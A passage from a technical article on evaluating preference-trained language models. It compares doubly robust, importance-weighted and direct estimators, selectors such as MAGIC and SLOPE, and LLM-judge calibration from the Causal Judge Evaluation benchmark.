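Xu and colleagues used two real datasets for training. TL;DR contains long Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) contains dialogues with an assistant. They trained DRPO once with a Bradley–Terry preference model and once with a general one. GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs on held-out prompts from each dataset, with the order of the two responses shuffled.

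On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. The Bradley–Terry version also beat seven other preference-training methods:

| Opponent | DRPO's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

These figures are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 comparisons per opponent. In that case, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the lead over ORPO is only just significant. The judge also had instructions to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear, so part of any lead could come from length.

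On HH, the general version of DRPO did best. The Bradley–Terry version beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and was about level with DPO. In a further test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, the methods beat the original fine-tuned model in 54% to 91% of comparisons, as judged by a system based on GPT-4-Turbo. DRPO was comparable to the three DPO variants designed for noisy labels and better than the others. Language models judged all the comparisons, so the results are only indirect evidence about human preferences.

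### Inferring the fault from an algorithm's results

Nobody knows the true preference model or reference policy for TL;DR or HH. Xu and colleagues nevertheless use TL;DR as an example of a wrong reference policy and HH as an example of a wrong preference model, citing two kinds of evidence.

The first is how the data and models were built. The fine-tuned model for TL;DR came from CleanRL, a project that publishes reinforcement learning implementations, and was trained on a filtered subset of the data. For HH, earlier research suggests that the labels contain noise that the Bradley–Terry form doesn't capture. This is reasonable evidence that one component is wrong in each dataset, but it doesn't show that the other is right. The same paper cites HH as a case where the responses may come from a different language model than the one in training. Its π̂_ref for HH was a small Qwen model fine-tuned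 on the chosen and rejected responses, which at best approximates whatever wrote them. The TL;DR reward model is also only a fitted model. Both components are probably wrong in both datasets, and double robustness guarantees nothing in that case.

The second kind of evidence is poor performance by a particular algorithm. Xu and colleagues suggest that a wrong reference policy contributed to DPO's weak results on TL;DR, since DPO depends on that policy. They take PPO's poor results on HH as partial support for the view that the Bradley–Terry form is wrong there, because PPO relies on the reward model.

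This evidence is weak because the algorithms also differ in how they optimise. PPO has to generate responses throughout training, estimate how much better each is than expected, and keep the KL divergence stable. Gopalan and colleagues note that this involves sensitive settings such as β, the clipping ranges and the learning rate. In the experiments on TL;DR, PPO could collapse at low numerical precision because its value function, which predicts future reward, didn't fit properly. On HH, it collapsed with overconfident reward models and learned to repeat high-scoring tokens. Xu and colleagues stabilised it by choosing the least-trained of three reward models and searching over KL penalties and learning rates, while DPO and most of its variants ran with default settings.

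On TL;DR, lowering the sampling temperature, which makes responses less random, improved DPO and made PPO worse, even though the reward model and reference policy stayed the same. DPO can also fail with a perfect reference policy if its policy class can't express the right reward.

A fairer comparison changes one component and keeps the optimiser the same. The two versions of DRPO on HH come close to this, and the one with the general preference model did better. That is more convincing evidence against the Bradley–Terry model than PPO's results, although the general model might have fitted the data better. With a correct π̂_ref, unclipped weights, a vanishing KL penalty and unlimited data, both versions would converge to equally good policies whatever their preference models got wrong. Clipping alone could explain why they didn't, so the result doesn't prove that π̂_ref is wrong. A team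 could measure the benefit of the correction itself by comparing ordinary DRPO with a run that sets the weights to zero and so trains on DM.

### Blending estimates with MAGIC

Researchers in off-policy evaluation have another way to avoid a diagnosis. They use the disagreement between estimates to decide how much to rely on each one. They aim for the lowest mean squared error, which is squared bias plus variance, so a slightly biased estimate can be the best choice if it is much less noisy.

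Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed an estimator of this kind called MAGIC. It applies to tasks in which a policy takes many actions in sequence. Importance weights get noisier with every step, so an analyst can use them for the first few steps and let a model predict the remaining rewards. Using no weights gives a purely model-based estimate, and using them at every step gives a version of DR with normalised weights. MAGIC blends these two extremes with estimates in between:

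1. Compute the estimate for several numbers of weighted steps, including both extremes.
2. Estimate the variances and covariances of these estimates from the data.
3. Compute a confidence interval around the fully weighted estimate.
4. Take each estimate's distance to this interval as its bias, with zero for any estimate inside it.
5. Choose blending weights x, none negative and summing to one, that minimise x′(Ω + bb′)x, where Ω is the covariance matrix and b is the list of biases.
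6. Report the blended estimate.

Measuring the distance to an interval rather than a single number keeps noise from being mistaken for bias. With little data, the interval is wide, so the model appears unbiased and gets most of the weight. As data accumulate, the interval narrows and any real bias becomes visible.

A win rate involves only one action per prompt, the whole response, so MAGIC blends only DM and DR. Its estimate of DM's bias is the reward-side gap, shortened by the distance from DR to the edge of DR's confidence interval. Suppose DM is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.005, DR is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.03, and the two are uncorrelated. A 50% interval around DR runs from 0.54 to 0.58, so the estimated bias of DM is 0.04. (The paper's text describes a 10% interval, but its formula gives 50%.) The best blend puts 36% of the weight on DM and gives 0.58. With nine times as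 much data and the same two estimates, the weight on DM falls to 3% and the blend gives 0.562.

Thomas and Brunskill tested MAGIC on simulated tasks. In ModelFail, the model's error levelled off above zero however much data it had. In ModelWin, the model quickly became accurate and beat the weighted estimates. MAGIC generally matched or beat the better method, although it fell slightly short of the model in ModelWin. In a hybrid task, where the model was wrong only about the early steps, MAGIC beat every other estimator, while a version limited to the two extremes did relatively poorly. A win rate allows only those two extremes, so MAGIC is less useful for preference data.

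### Selecting an estimate with SLOPE

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a method that selects one estimate instead of blending several. SLOPE needs to know how noisy each estimate is but never estimates any bias:

1. Order the estimates from least biased and noisiest to most biased and most precise. For a win rate the natural order is IS, DR, DM.
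2. Give each an interval of four standard errors on either side.
3. Go through the list for as long as all the intervals so far share at least one point.
4. Select the last estimate before they stop doing so.

If the intervals share a point, every estimate so far could be unbiased, so SLOPE selects the most precise one. An interval that doesn't overlap the range shared by the earlier ones indicates bias.

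Suppose the IS, DR and DM estimates are 0.55, 0.56 and 0.62, with standard errors of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.005. With intervals of four standard errors on each side, all three include 0.60 to 0.64, so SLOPE selects DM. If four times as much data gave the same estimates, the standard errors would halve. DR's interval would then end at 0.60 and DM's would start at 0.61, so SLOPE would select DR.

Su and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the selected estimate is at most

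6(1 + 1/κ) · min_i { B(i) + CNF(i) },

where B(i) is a bound on the bias of estimate i, CNF(i) is a bound on its random error, and κ is the smallest ratio between one random-error bound and the one before it. If these bounds never shrink by more than half from one estimate to the next, the multiplier is 18. The guarantee is loose, but it requires no knowledge of the biases. Across 106 reinforcement learning conditions, SLOPE was significantly better than MAGIC in 25% and significantly worse in 16%.

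Neither method identifies a faulty component, and both assume that the reference policy is right. That assumption is reasonable when a company has recorded its own policy's probabilities, but less so for preference data. In the two-response example with only π̂_ref wrong, IS converges to 0.667, while DR and DM converge to the true value of 0.56. With enough data, the intervals of IS and DR no longer overlap, so SLOPE stops at the first estimate and selects IS, the only wrong estimate. MAGIC avoids this mistake because it measures bias relative to DR, but if ĝ is also wrong, DR is wrong too and MAGIC converges to it.

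### How well selectors work

Su and colleagues argued that cross-validation can't choose between estimators, because nobody has an unbiased and precise standard for comparison. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, replied that an unbiased but noisy standard is enough. Their method repeatedly splits the log in two, computes each candidate's estimate on one part and a validator's estimate, using either IS or DR, on the other, and averages the squared differences. It then adds one standard error to each average, to avoid choosing an estimator that did well by luck, and selects the estimator with the lowest total.

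Cief and colleagues tested cross-validation on nine classification datasets converted into off-policy problems, choosing among IS, DM and DR. It did better on average than SLOPE. IS and DR are both unbiased when the weights are right, so their intervals often overlapped and SLOPE mostly chose DR, however well DR performed. SLOPE therefore did worse when the target policy preferred low-value actions, because DR was no longer the best estimate. Cief and colleagues also found that a biased validator tends to favour estimates with a similar bias. If π̂_ref is wrong, using IS as the validator could therefore lead cross-validation to choose IS.

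A recent comparison suggests that the original objection still applies when overlap is poor. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) studies systems that recommend items from large catalogues. In one company's logs, the effective sample size for individual items was only about 0.3% of the number of records. Grouping similar items makes the weights less noisy but introduces bias, so the analyst has to choose how coarse the groups should be. In simulations with 7,339 items, SLOPE achieved 67% to 81% of the improvement possible with access to the true values. Cross-validation did worse than a rule that used only variances, with a typical error of 0.133 compared with 0.096, because its unbiased validator had to work with individual items, a problem that also arises with long responses.

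The newest work, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026), selects each component separately, using one tournament for models of future reward and another for importance ratios. The reward tournament multiplies each candidate's prediction errors by its differences from the other candidates, averages the products on held-out data, and subtracts a penalty. The candidate whose worst score is lowest wins. The method was competitive with the leading alternative, LSTD-Tournament, and often more accurate on Hopper, a simulated robot task. It comes closer to a diagnosis than MAGIC or SLOPE because it examines one component at a time. But its guarantees compare the winner with the best available candidate, so if all of a team's reward models are bad, the method will still select one of them.

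### What a tolerant method leaves unrepaired

The main objection to these methods is that a good estimate doesn't show a team what to repair. In the two-response example, DR gives 0.56 with a preference model that predicts 0.9 instead of 0.7. If the team uses that preference model to train a policy with PPO or to filter new data, nothing corrects the model's error. The same DR estimate could also come from a good preference model and a bad reference policy, in which case retraining the reward model would waste money.

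An unrepaired fault also leaves DR unprotected against a second one. While ĝ is wrong, DR is only as reliable as the weights, so a software update that changes the recorded probabilities changes the estimate. In the example, changing π̂_ref(A) from 0.5 to 0.4 moves DR from 0.56 to 0.537. The same change would have had no effect if the team had already repaired ĝ.

Selectors also complicate comparisons between policies. SLOPE might select DM for one policy and DR for another, so a 0.03 difference in their win rates could come from the change of method. Using DR for both avoids this but gives up the precision that selection was meant to provide.

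Some faults affect both components. In the lending simulation, Prado and colleagues report that intervals from a simple doubly robust estimate usually contained the true value, but mostly missed it when hidden factors influenced both the lender's choices and repayment. Combining the same two models in a better way would not have supplied the missing information.

If the team only has to make one decision about one policy, these objections may not matter much, and a precise enough DR estimate could be sufficient. If the team will reuse the components, it can still use DR for the decision and record the correction separately, since that correction is the reward-side gap. The policy-side gap takes one more calculation on the same records. Neither gap requires more labels, so the team can use DR and still keep the evidence about what needs repair.

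## The case for fresh responses and fresh labels

The gaps, the doubly robust estimate and the methods for choosing between estimates all rely on labels that people gave to the reference policy's responses. If the target policy writes very differently, those labels contain little information about it, however an analyst combines them. A team that can run the target policy can instead generate new responses from it, have people label a random sample, and use those labels without importance weights.

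Landesberg and Narayan make the fullest case for fresh responses and fresh labels in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the new policy, but generating text with a language model is cheap compared with grading it. They therefore have every policy answer the same prompts. A cheap language model judge scores all the answers, and an expensive grader, called the oracle, scores a small random share. They then fit a function that predicts oracle scores from the judge's scores, and average the predictions for each policy.

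This is a version of DM in which a calibrated judge replaces the preference model, and each response gets its own score instead of being compared with another. The method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the judge's score rises. An optional first step also accounts for response length, because judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality.

### The benchmark

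The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users chat with anonymous models. Of the 5,000 that Landesberg and Narayan started with, 39 dropped out because the service hosting the models returned missing or inconsistent probabilities, which left 4,961. Five policies answered each one:

- the reference policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
- a clone, with the same model and prompt but a different random seed
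- the same model with a changed system prompt, which asked it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that helped the user most
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately unhelpful policy, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five labelling rates, with 50 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 16,250 runs.

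The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the oracle was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score. Both had the same grading instructions, so the benchmark measures how well a small OpenAI model can predict a larger one's scores after calibration. If the two share a bias, the benchmark can't detect it. The current documentation for Landesberg and Narayan's software, *CJE*, calls the benchmark a "model-reference study, not human validation".

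The documentation also describes a check against physicians' grades on 29,511 records from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the labels. This is better evidence about human judgement, but it comes from one random split of existing data and doesn't test whether the calibration carries over to a new policy.

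### What happened to the importance weights

To compute the weights, Landesberg and Narayan sent each of the reference policy's responses back to the hosting service and obtained its probability under every policy. They then calculated the effective sample size (ESS), which shows how many equally weighted responses would be as informative:

| Target policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Hill index, raw weights |
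| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 |

The clone is the same policy as the reference, so every weight should be 1 and the ESS about 100%. An ESS of 26% means the service gave the same text different probabilities on different occasions. If the log weights were roughly normal, the two probabilities would typically differ by a factor of about three. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to nondeterminism in the service and rounding when it adds up log-probabilities.

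Landesberg and Narayan sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and say that the probabilities match the sampling distribution because they didn't truncate it. This is true only if the service applied the temperature before reporting the probabilities. Otherwise, the resulting error would cancel for the clone but not for a policy with a different model or prompt.

The Hill indices of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.13 also look suspicious. Correct weights average at most 1, so their true tail index can't be below 1. Either the probabilities are wrong, or 4,961 responses are too few to show the real tail, or both.

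With the changed system prompt, the ESS is 0.6%, equivalent to about 30 responses. Scoring errors probably explain only part of the low ESS. If they were as large as the clone's and independent of the real differences between the policies, correct probabilities would have raised the ESS only to about 0.6%/0.26 = 2.3%.

Landesberg and Narayan tried to stabilise the weights. They fitted two step functions of the judge's score to the weights, one that never falls and one that never rises. They then replaced the weights with a blend of these functions and a constant weight of 1, chosen to minimise the variance. By default the method also caps the variance at 1, which guarantees an ESS of at least 50% whatever the data. The ESS rose above 80% for every policy, but the weighted estimate still ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

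They had expected stabilisation to work, and they attribute its failure to poor coverage. A simpler explanation is that the stabilised weights are too close to 1. If every weight is 1, the weighted estimate equals the reference policy's average score, whichever policy is being evaluated. If the weights average 1, the estimate can differ from that score by at most the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the rewards. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a public sample of the benchmark in which GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.227. An ESS of 84.6% implies a standard deviation of 0.43 for the weights, so the estimate for the unhelpful policy could be at most about 0.10 below the reference policy's score. The true difference was at least 0.27 according to Landesberg and Narayan's figures, and 0.645 on the 20 prompts that Sood compared.

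The error figures fit this explanation. Stabilisation cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, almost as low as the direct estimate's 0.022. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy. The remaining policies are about as good as the reference policy, so giving them all roughly the same score produces small errors but a useless ranking.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate. Let T be a set of responses typical of the target policy, let α be the probability that the target policy's response is in T, and let β be the same probability for the reference policy. With n logged responses, the limit is

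SE ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²).

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label noise among responses in T. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their probability within T, and it is zero if they spread it in the same proportions.

The proof has four steps:

1. The variance of a weighted label is at least the average of the squared weight times the variance of the label itself, because grading the same response again could give a different result.
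2. Leaving out every response outside T can only make this average smaller.
3. Inside T, the weights average α/β. If they are all equal, their squares contribute β · (α/β)² = α²/β to the overall average. If they vary, the contribution is larger by the factor 1 + χ².
4. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the limit.

Suppose 90% of the target policy's responses are in T but only 10% of the reference policy's are. The weights in T then average 9, and α/√β is 2.8, so the standard error is at least 2.8 times σ/√n, even if both policies give the responses within T the same relative probabilities.

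Landesberg and Narayan estimate β with a diagnostic called target-typicality coverage (TTC). They score each of the target policy's own responses by its average negative log-probability per token under that policy, so less likely responses score higher, and set a cutoff that 90% of the scores fall below. TTC is the share of logged responses that also score below the cutoff. They recommend against weighted estimates when TTC is under 70%. TTC uses only the target policy's probabilities, so a team can compute it without knowing where the logged responses came from.

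The published results also allow a check of how much of the problem TTC captures. Dividing the full inflation factor by α/√β gives the part due to mismatch within T:

| Target policy | TTC | α/√β | Mismatch within T | Full factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Changed system prompt | 49.4% | 1.3 | 47 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.1 | 12 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 21 | 37.6 |

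Poor coverage of T at most doubles the standard error, and the rest of the increase comes from mismatch within T. Of the three policies below the cutoff, the changed system prompt has the best coverage, but its standard error grows by the largest factor. TTC can therefore be used to detect that two policies differ, but it is a poor measure of how much precision the analyst will lose.

The factors themselves are doubtful. For weights that average 1, the squared factor can't exceed n/ESS, because it averages the squared weights over only part of the data. The clone satisfies this limit, with a squared factor of 3.6 and an n/ESS of 3.8. For the changed system prompt, however, the squared factor is about 3,700 and n/ESS is 167. At least one of these numbers must be badly off, and weights with such heavy tails make both hard to estimate.

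The bound has two other weaknesses when the labels are human preferences. First, σ is the noise of the least noisy label in T, so if people are unanimous about even one kind of response there, σ and the bound are both zero. The real standard error may still be large. Second, the proof uses the correct weights. Stabilised weights add bias to reduce variance, so their standard error can be below the bound, and the bound doesn't explain their poor ranking.

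A simulation provides better evidence that poor coverage is a problem even without scoring errors. Landesberg and Narayan removed those errors by generating sequences from known probabilities. For medium and large differences between the policies, TTC fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The weighted estimate's typical error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the direct estimate's stayed near 0.01. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of wrong probabilities and poor coverage in the real benchmark.

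### Direct and doubly robust accuracy

The direct estimate with the length adjustment ordered 94.4% of policy pairs correctly, averaged over all sample sizes and labelling rates. The best doubly robust estimate ordered 94.1% correctly, and the one with raw weights only 79.1%. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust approach to do best because it combines logged data with fresh responses. They conclude that when overlap is poor, the weighted correction adds noise instead of information.

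The near-tie is weak evidence about DR in its usual form. An ordinary DR correction multiplies the weights by the difference between a label and a prediction. This one used the difference between the predictions of two calibration functions, one fitted to all the labelled data and the other fitted without the fold that contained the response. Two such functions usually give similar predictions, so a correction built this way is usually small and the result is close to DM.

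The version of the direct estimate that they recommend for confidence intervals does use labels in this way. It is

average of f over all new responses + average of (Y − f) over the labelled ones,

where Y is the oracle's score and f is the calibrated prediction. (For labelled responses, f comes from a function fitted to other data.) If the labelled responses are a random sample of the target policy's, this is a doubly robust estimate whose weights depend only on how often the team labels a response. The team chooses that rate itself, so the weights can't be misspecified.

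Without the correction, nominal 95% intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in the benchmark. Adding the correction and a bootstrap that refits the calibration function on each resample raised coverage to about 95%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem independently in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and, according to Landesberg and Narayan, also found that uncorrected intervals could miss the true value every time.

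### How many logged pairs the reward-side test would need

The ESS figures show what poor overlap would do to the reward-side test. In the earlier example with two responses, about 90 labelled pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.06. The weights there had a variance of 0.36. When weights average 1, ESS/n = 1 / (1 + variance), so an ESS of 0.6% corresponds to a variance of

1/0.006 − 1 ≈ 166.

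If the preference model is nearly right and people are about evenly split, the variance of each pair's contribution to the gap is one eighth of this, or about 20.7. The power formula then gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 20.7 / 0.06² ≈ 45,000 pairs.

The calculation assumes that a preference dataset would have the same ESS as the benchmark, that the two responses in each pair are independent, and that the weights are correct. Changing the assumptions changes the answer considerably:

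| Change | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45,000 |
| People split 80–20 instead of evenly | 29,000 |
| ESS of 2.3%, after allowing for scoring errors | 12,000 |
| Gap of 0.20 instead of 0.06 | 4,100 |
| Gap of 0.02 instead of 0.06 | 410,000 |

Even these numbers may be optimistic, because the formula's normal approximation is poor for such heavy-tailed weights. Clipping the weights could reduce the number of pairs needed, but it would hide errors on responses the reference policy rarely generates.

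With fresh labels, people compare the target policy's new responses with logged ones, and the analyst averages Z − ĝ without weights. Each difference has a variance of at most about ¼ if ĝ is nearly right, so detecting a gap of 0.06 takes no more than 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 545 comparisons. That is about one eightieth of 45,000, and it doesn't grow as the policies become more different.

Fresh labels aren't always more efficient, though. In the two-response example, the fresh test needs about 540 comparisons and the logged test only 90. For evenly split preferences, the two tests need the same number when the weights have a variance of 2, or an ESS of one third. At a higher ESS, the logged test needs fewer pairs, and the team already has them. Landesberg and Narayan set a similar minimum ESS for using logged data, 30%.

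### The mean-residual audit

A calibration function fitted to one policy's responses may not suit another's. The judge may, for example, be too generous to a style that only the new policy uses. Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for this, which they call a transport audit:

1. Fit the calibration function f to labelled responses from the reference policy.
2. Label a random sample of the target policy's responses. They suggest 50 to 200.
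3. Subtract the prediction f from each label and average the differences, called residuals.
4. Test whether the average differs from zero, with a correction if there are several policies.

The average residual is the target policy's true average score minus its average predicted score, so the direct estimate is unbiased exactly when the average residual is zero.

In the benchmark, the clone, the larger model and the changed system prompt all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge rated its answers 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy still had the lowest estimated score. When a policy fails, a team can add the average residual to the estimate, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate on the new policy's responses or withhold its score.

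Landesberg and Narayan repeated the audit on programming problems, using unit tests instead of a language model as the oracle. Two GPT-4o policies with different prompts passed. A deliberately buggy policy failed, with a residual of −0.28, and so did GPT-4o mini, with −0.065. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, and they suspect that it favoured its own style. But it was also worse at programming than the policy used for calibration, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

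The audit is the reward-side test without importance weights. For preference data, the residual is Z − ĝ(X, y, Y′), where y is a new response from the target policy and Y′ is a logged opponent. The mean residual is the true win rate minus the expected value of DM. The reward-side gap estimates the same difference when the weights are right. In the two-response example where ĝ overrates A, 40% of fresh comparisons put the target policy's A against a logged B, and their average residual is −0.2. Another 10% put its B against a logged A, with an average residual of +0.2. The rest pair identical responses and have an average residual of zero. The overall mean is −0.08 + 0.02 = −0.06, the same as the reward-side gap.

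The formula contains no reference probabilities, so the audit doesn't test π̂_ref. This doesn't matter if the team only needs a win rate, because a direct estimate from fresh responses doesn't use π̂_ref either. But a team that plans to train with DPO or reweight the old labels still has to check its reference probabilities separately, whatever the audit's result.

A pass means more when the audit uses more labels. In Sood's sample, the judge's and GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.39, which implies residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.21. An audit then has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.08 with 50 labels or 0.04 with 200. Preference labels are noisier because each is 0 or 1. For evenly split pairs, the corresponding biases are 0.20 and 0.10. An audit of this size would easily catch the unhelpful policy but could miss an error large enough to reverse a close comparison.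 The current version of *CJE* can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the judge overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, a policy that writes equal numbers of each will pass. If its next version writes 80% long answers, the estimate will be 0.06 too high. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately within ten bands of the score, which helps only if the errors differ between bands. A team that expects length to matter would do better to group the residuals by length. Either way, each group has fewer labels, so its average is noisier.

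### Fresh labels from an unrepresentative sample

Fresh labels settle the question only if they are a random sample of the right judgements. Landesberg and Narayan tested what happens when they are not, using 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. When wins made up about half of both the calibration data and the test data, their method was more accurate than an older correction based on how often the judge errs in each direction. But their estimate was 0.14 too low when wins made up only 30% of the calibration data, and 0.14 too high when wins made up 70%. The older correction had an average bias of less than 0.007 throughout. A team that labels only the responses its judge likes, or only those that users complained about, could introduce this kind of error.

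Labellers can also be unrepresentative. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) consider ratings from crowdworkers who differ from a system's eventual users and may skip sensitive content. The researchers ask a language model to rate each response as a person with given characteristics would, and use these "persona" ratings to help predict human ones. The estimate averages these predictions over the target population, then adds a correction from the human ratings, with weights that account for which people rated which responses. It has the same form as DR and works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

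These weights don't depend on the probability that a policy wrote a response. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from the raters' characteristics and a numerical summary of the text, which avoids multiplying hundreds of token probabilities. In simulations based partly on real ratings, their intervals stayed accurate under more severe sampling bias than those of two leading methods that assume random labelling. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics give the same ratings on average in both populations. If an unrecorded trait affects their ratings, both components can be wrong at once.

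If the new labellers have different tastes from those who labelled the log, or follow new guidelines, the audit's average residual will include that difference as well as any error in the preference model. To separate the two, the team can mix some of the old pairs into the new batch and check whether the new labellers label them the same way.

### Costs and the cases where logged data are enough

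In the benchmark, scoring all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Calibrating the judge on 5% of the reference policy's responses and reusing that calibration for all five policies cost $4.05, which is 14 times cheaper. With all the prompts, this method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. The $4.05 excludes the audits. Labelling 50 to 200 responses from each of the other four policies would add between $0.44 and $1.76, which would still leave the method about nine times cheaper at worst.

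Human labels cost much more than a fraction of a cent each, which makes the choice harder. Landesberg and Narayan derive the best ratio of labels to judge scores:

labels / scores = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance).

The two variances measure how much noise one label and one judge score each add to the final estimate. At the benchmark's prices, the best ratio of labels to responses was about 17%. If labels cost 100 times as much, it would fall to 1.7%, or 17 labels for every 1,000 responses. That is fewer than the 20 labels per policy that the *CJE* documentation recommends, and far too few for an audit to detect small errors.

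A cheap judge might be more useful for comparing responses than for scoring them. Sood found that 61% of the judge's scores in the public sample were exactly 0.85, so a score gives little information about how good a response is. He recommends using the judge to predict which of two responses wins. On 49 prompts, GPT-5 had scored both the reference policy's response and another policy's. The judge picked a winner on 26 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 (85%). It agreed on all 18 comparisons that involved the unhelpful policy, but on only 4 of the other 8. Eight comparisons are too few to show that the judge can't distinguish between similar policies, but they provide no evidence that it can.

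Logged data are still useful when responses are short, when the two policies are nearly identical, or when the policy only chooses among a few options, such as which software tool to call. They may also be the only choice if the team can't run the target policy or the outcome takes months to observe. Landesberg and Narayan used to recommend weighted and doubly robust estimates in their software when overlap looked healthy, but have since moved both to an older version they no longer develop.

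Before relying on logged data, a team has to check the recorded probabilities as well as the overlap. The clone passed the 70% coverage threshold with a TTC of 80% even though its probabilities were wrong.

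## When the gaps blame the wrong model or miss the fault

The zeros in the four-case table hold only if at least one component is right and the log covers the target policy's responses. Even then, the estimates measure what the team wants only if the prompts and labels are the right ones. When one of these conditions fails, the gaps can form a clear pattern that points to the wrong component.

### Both models wrong

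A gap is the difference between two errors:

DR − DM = (error of DR) − (error of DM).

The same holds for IS. If DR is wrong, its error affects both gaps, so the more accurate estimate can have the larger gap.

In the two-response example, where the true win rate is 0.56, suppose ĝ(A, B) is 0.95 instead of 0.7 and π̂_ref(A) is 0.6 instead of 0.5. DM is then 0.635, IS is 0.50 and DR is 0.583. The reward-side gap is −0.052 and the policy-side gap is 0.083, so an analyst who starts with the larger gap would work on π̂_ref first. But DM has the larger error, 0.075 compared with 0.06 for IS.

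A wrong π̂_ref can hide a wrong preference model. In the mislabelled example, where the team uses the target policy as π̂_ref, the weights are all equal, so the reward-side gap is zero for any ĝ. With ĝ(A, B) at 0.9, DM and DR are both 0.62 and IS is 0.50, so only the reference policy appears to be wrong. If the preference model outputs 0.5 for every pair, all three estimates are 0.50 and both gaps are zero, although both models are wrong.

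To expose these faults, the analyst needs to check each component without using the other. A calibration check, which doesn't use the weights, shows that in the first example people choose A in 70% of the mixed pairs, while the model predicts 95%. A balance test, which doesn't use the preference model, shows that A has a weighted share of 67% in the log, while the target policy writes A 80% of the time.

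### Kang and Schafer's simulation and the replies

The best-known argument about what happens when both models are wrong comes from missing-data statistics. Kang and Schafer loosely modelled their simulation on a study of dieting and body mass in high-school students. Four hidden, normally distributed variables determine each person's outcome and chance of responding. About half the people respond, and their mean outcome is 200, compared with 210 for everyone. The analyst sees only four distorted versions of the hidden variables and fits an ordinary linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for responding.

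Both models are wrong but look fine. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, its residuals showed little sign of trouble, and a standard test of the response model found nothing (p = 0.20). The fitted values from each wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct one. Over 1,000 samples of each size, the results with both models wrong were:

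| Estimate | Mean error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Mean error, 1,000 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Weighted, normalised | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| Standard doubly robust | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |
| Best doubly robust version tried | −1.27 | 3.51 | −1.49 | 2.10 |

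None of the doubly robust methods Kang and Schafer tried did better than plain regression. They concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

Robins and colleagues replied that the weights were far too variable for any estimator to be reliable. When they repeated the simulation, two of the samples of 1,000 people gave doubly robust estimates of −2,213 and −175. Each estimate was due to one person in the sample. In one of the samples, that person's correct weight was 38.7, but the fitted weight was 17,068.

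They also argued that the design happened to suit regression, and they tested this by reversing the roles, so that the analyst saw the outcomes that had previously been missing. Regression then had larger bias and mean squared error than every doubly robust method they tried.

Tan (2007), in *Comment: Understanding OR, PS and DR*, found another reversal by accident after changing one of the four distorted variables. The wrong outcome model now looked better than before, with fitted values that correlated at 0.99 with the correct ones, but regression did worse. With 200 people, its root mean squared error was 4.04, compared with 2.74 for Tan's doubly robust estimator. Tan notes that the usual checks can't detect an outcome model's errors where it has to extrapolate because few outcomes are observed.

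None of these papers computed the gaps, but their published averages give them. The following figures are for 200 people, with both models wrong and unnormalised weights:

| Simulation | Regression error | Weighted error | DR error | DR − regression | DR − weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | −0.4 | 16.9 | −4.9 | −4.5 | −21.8 |
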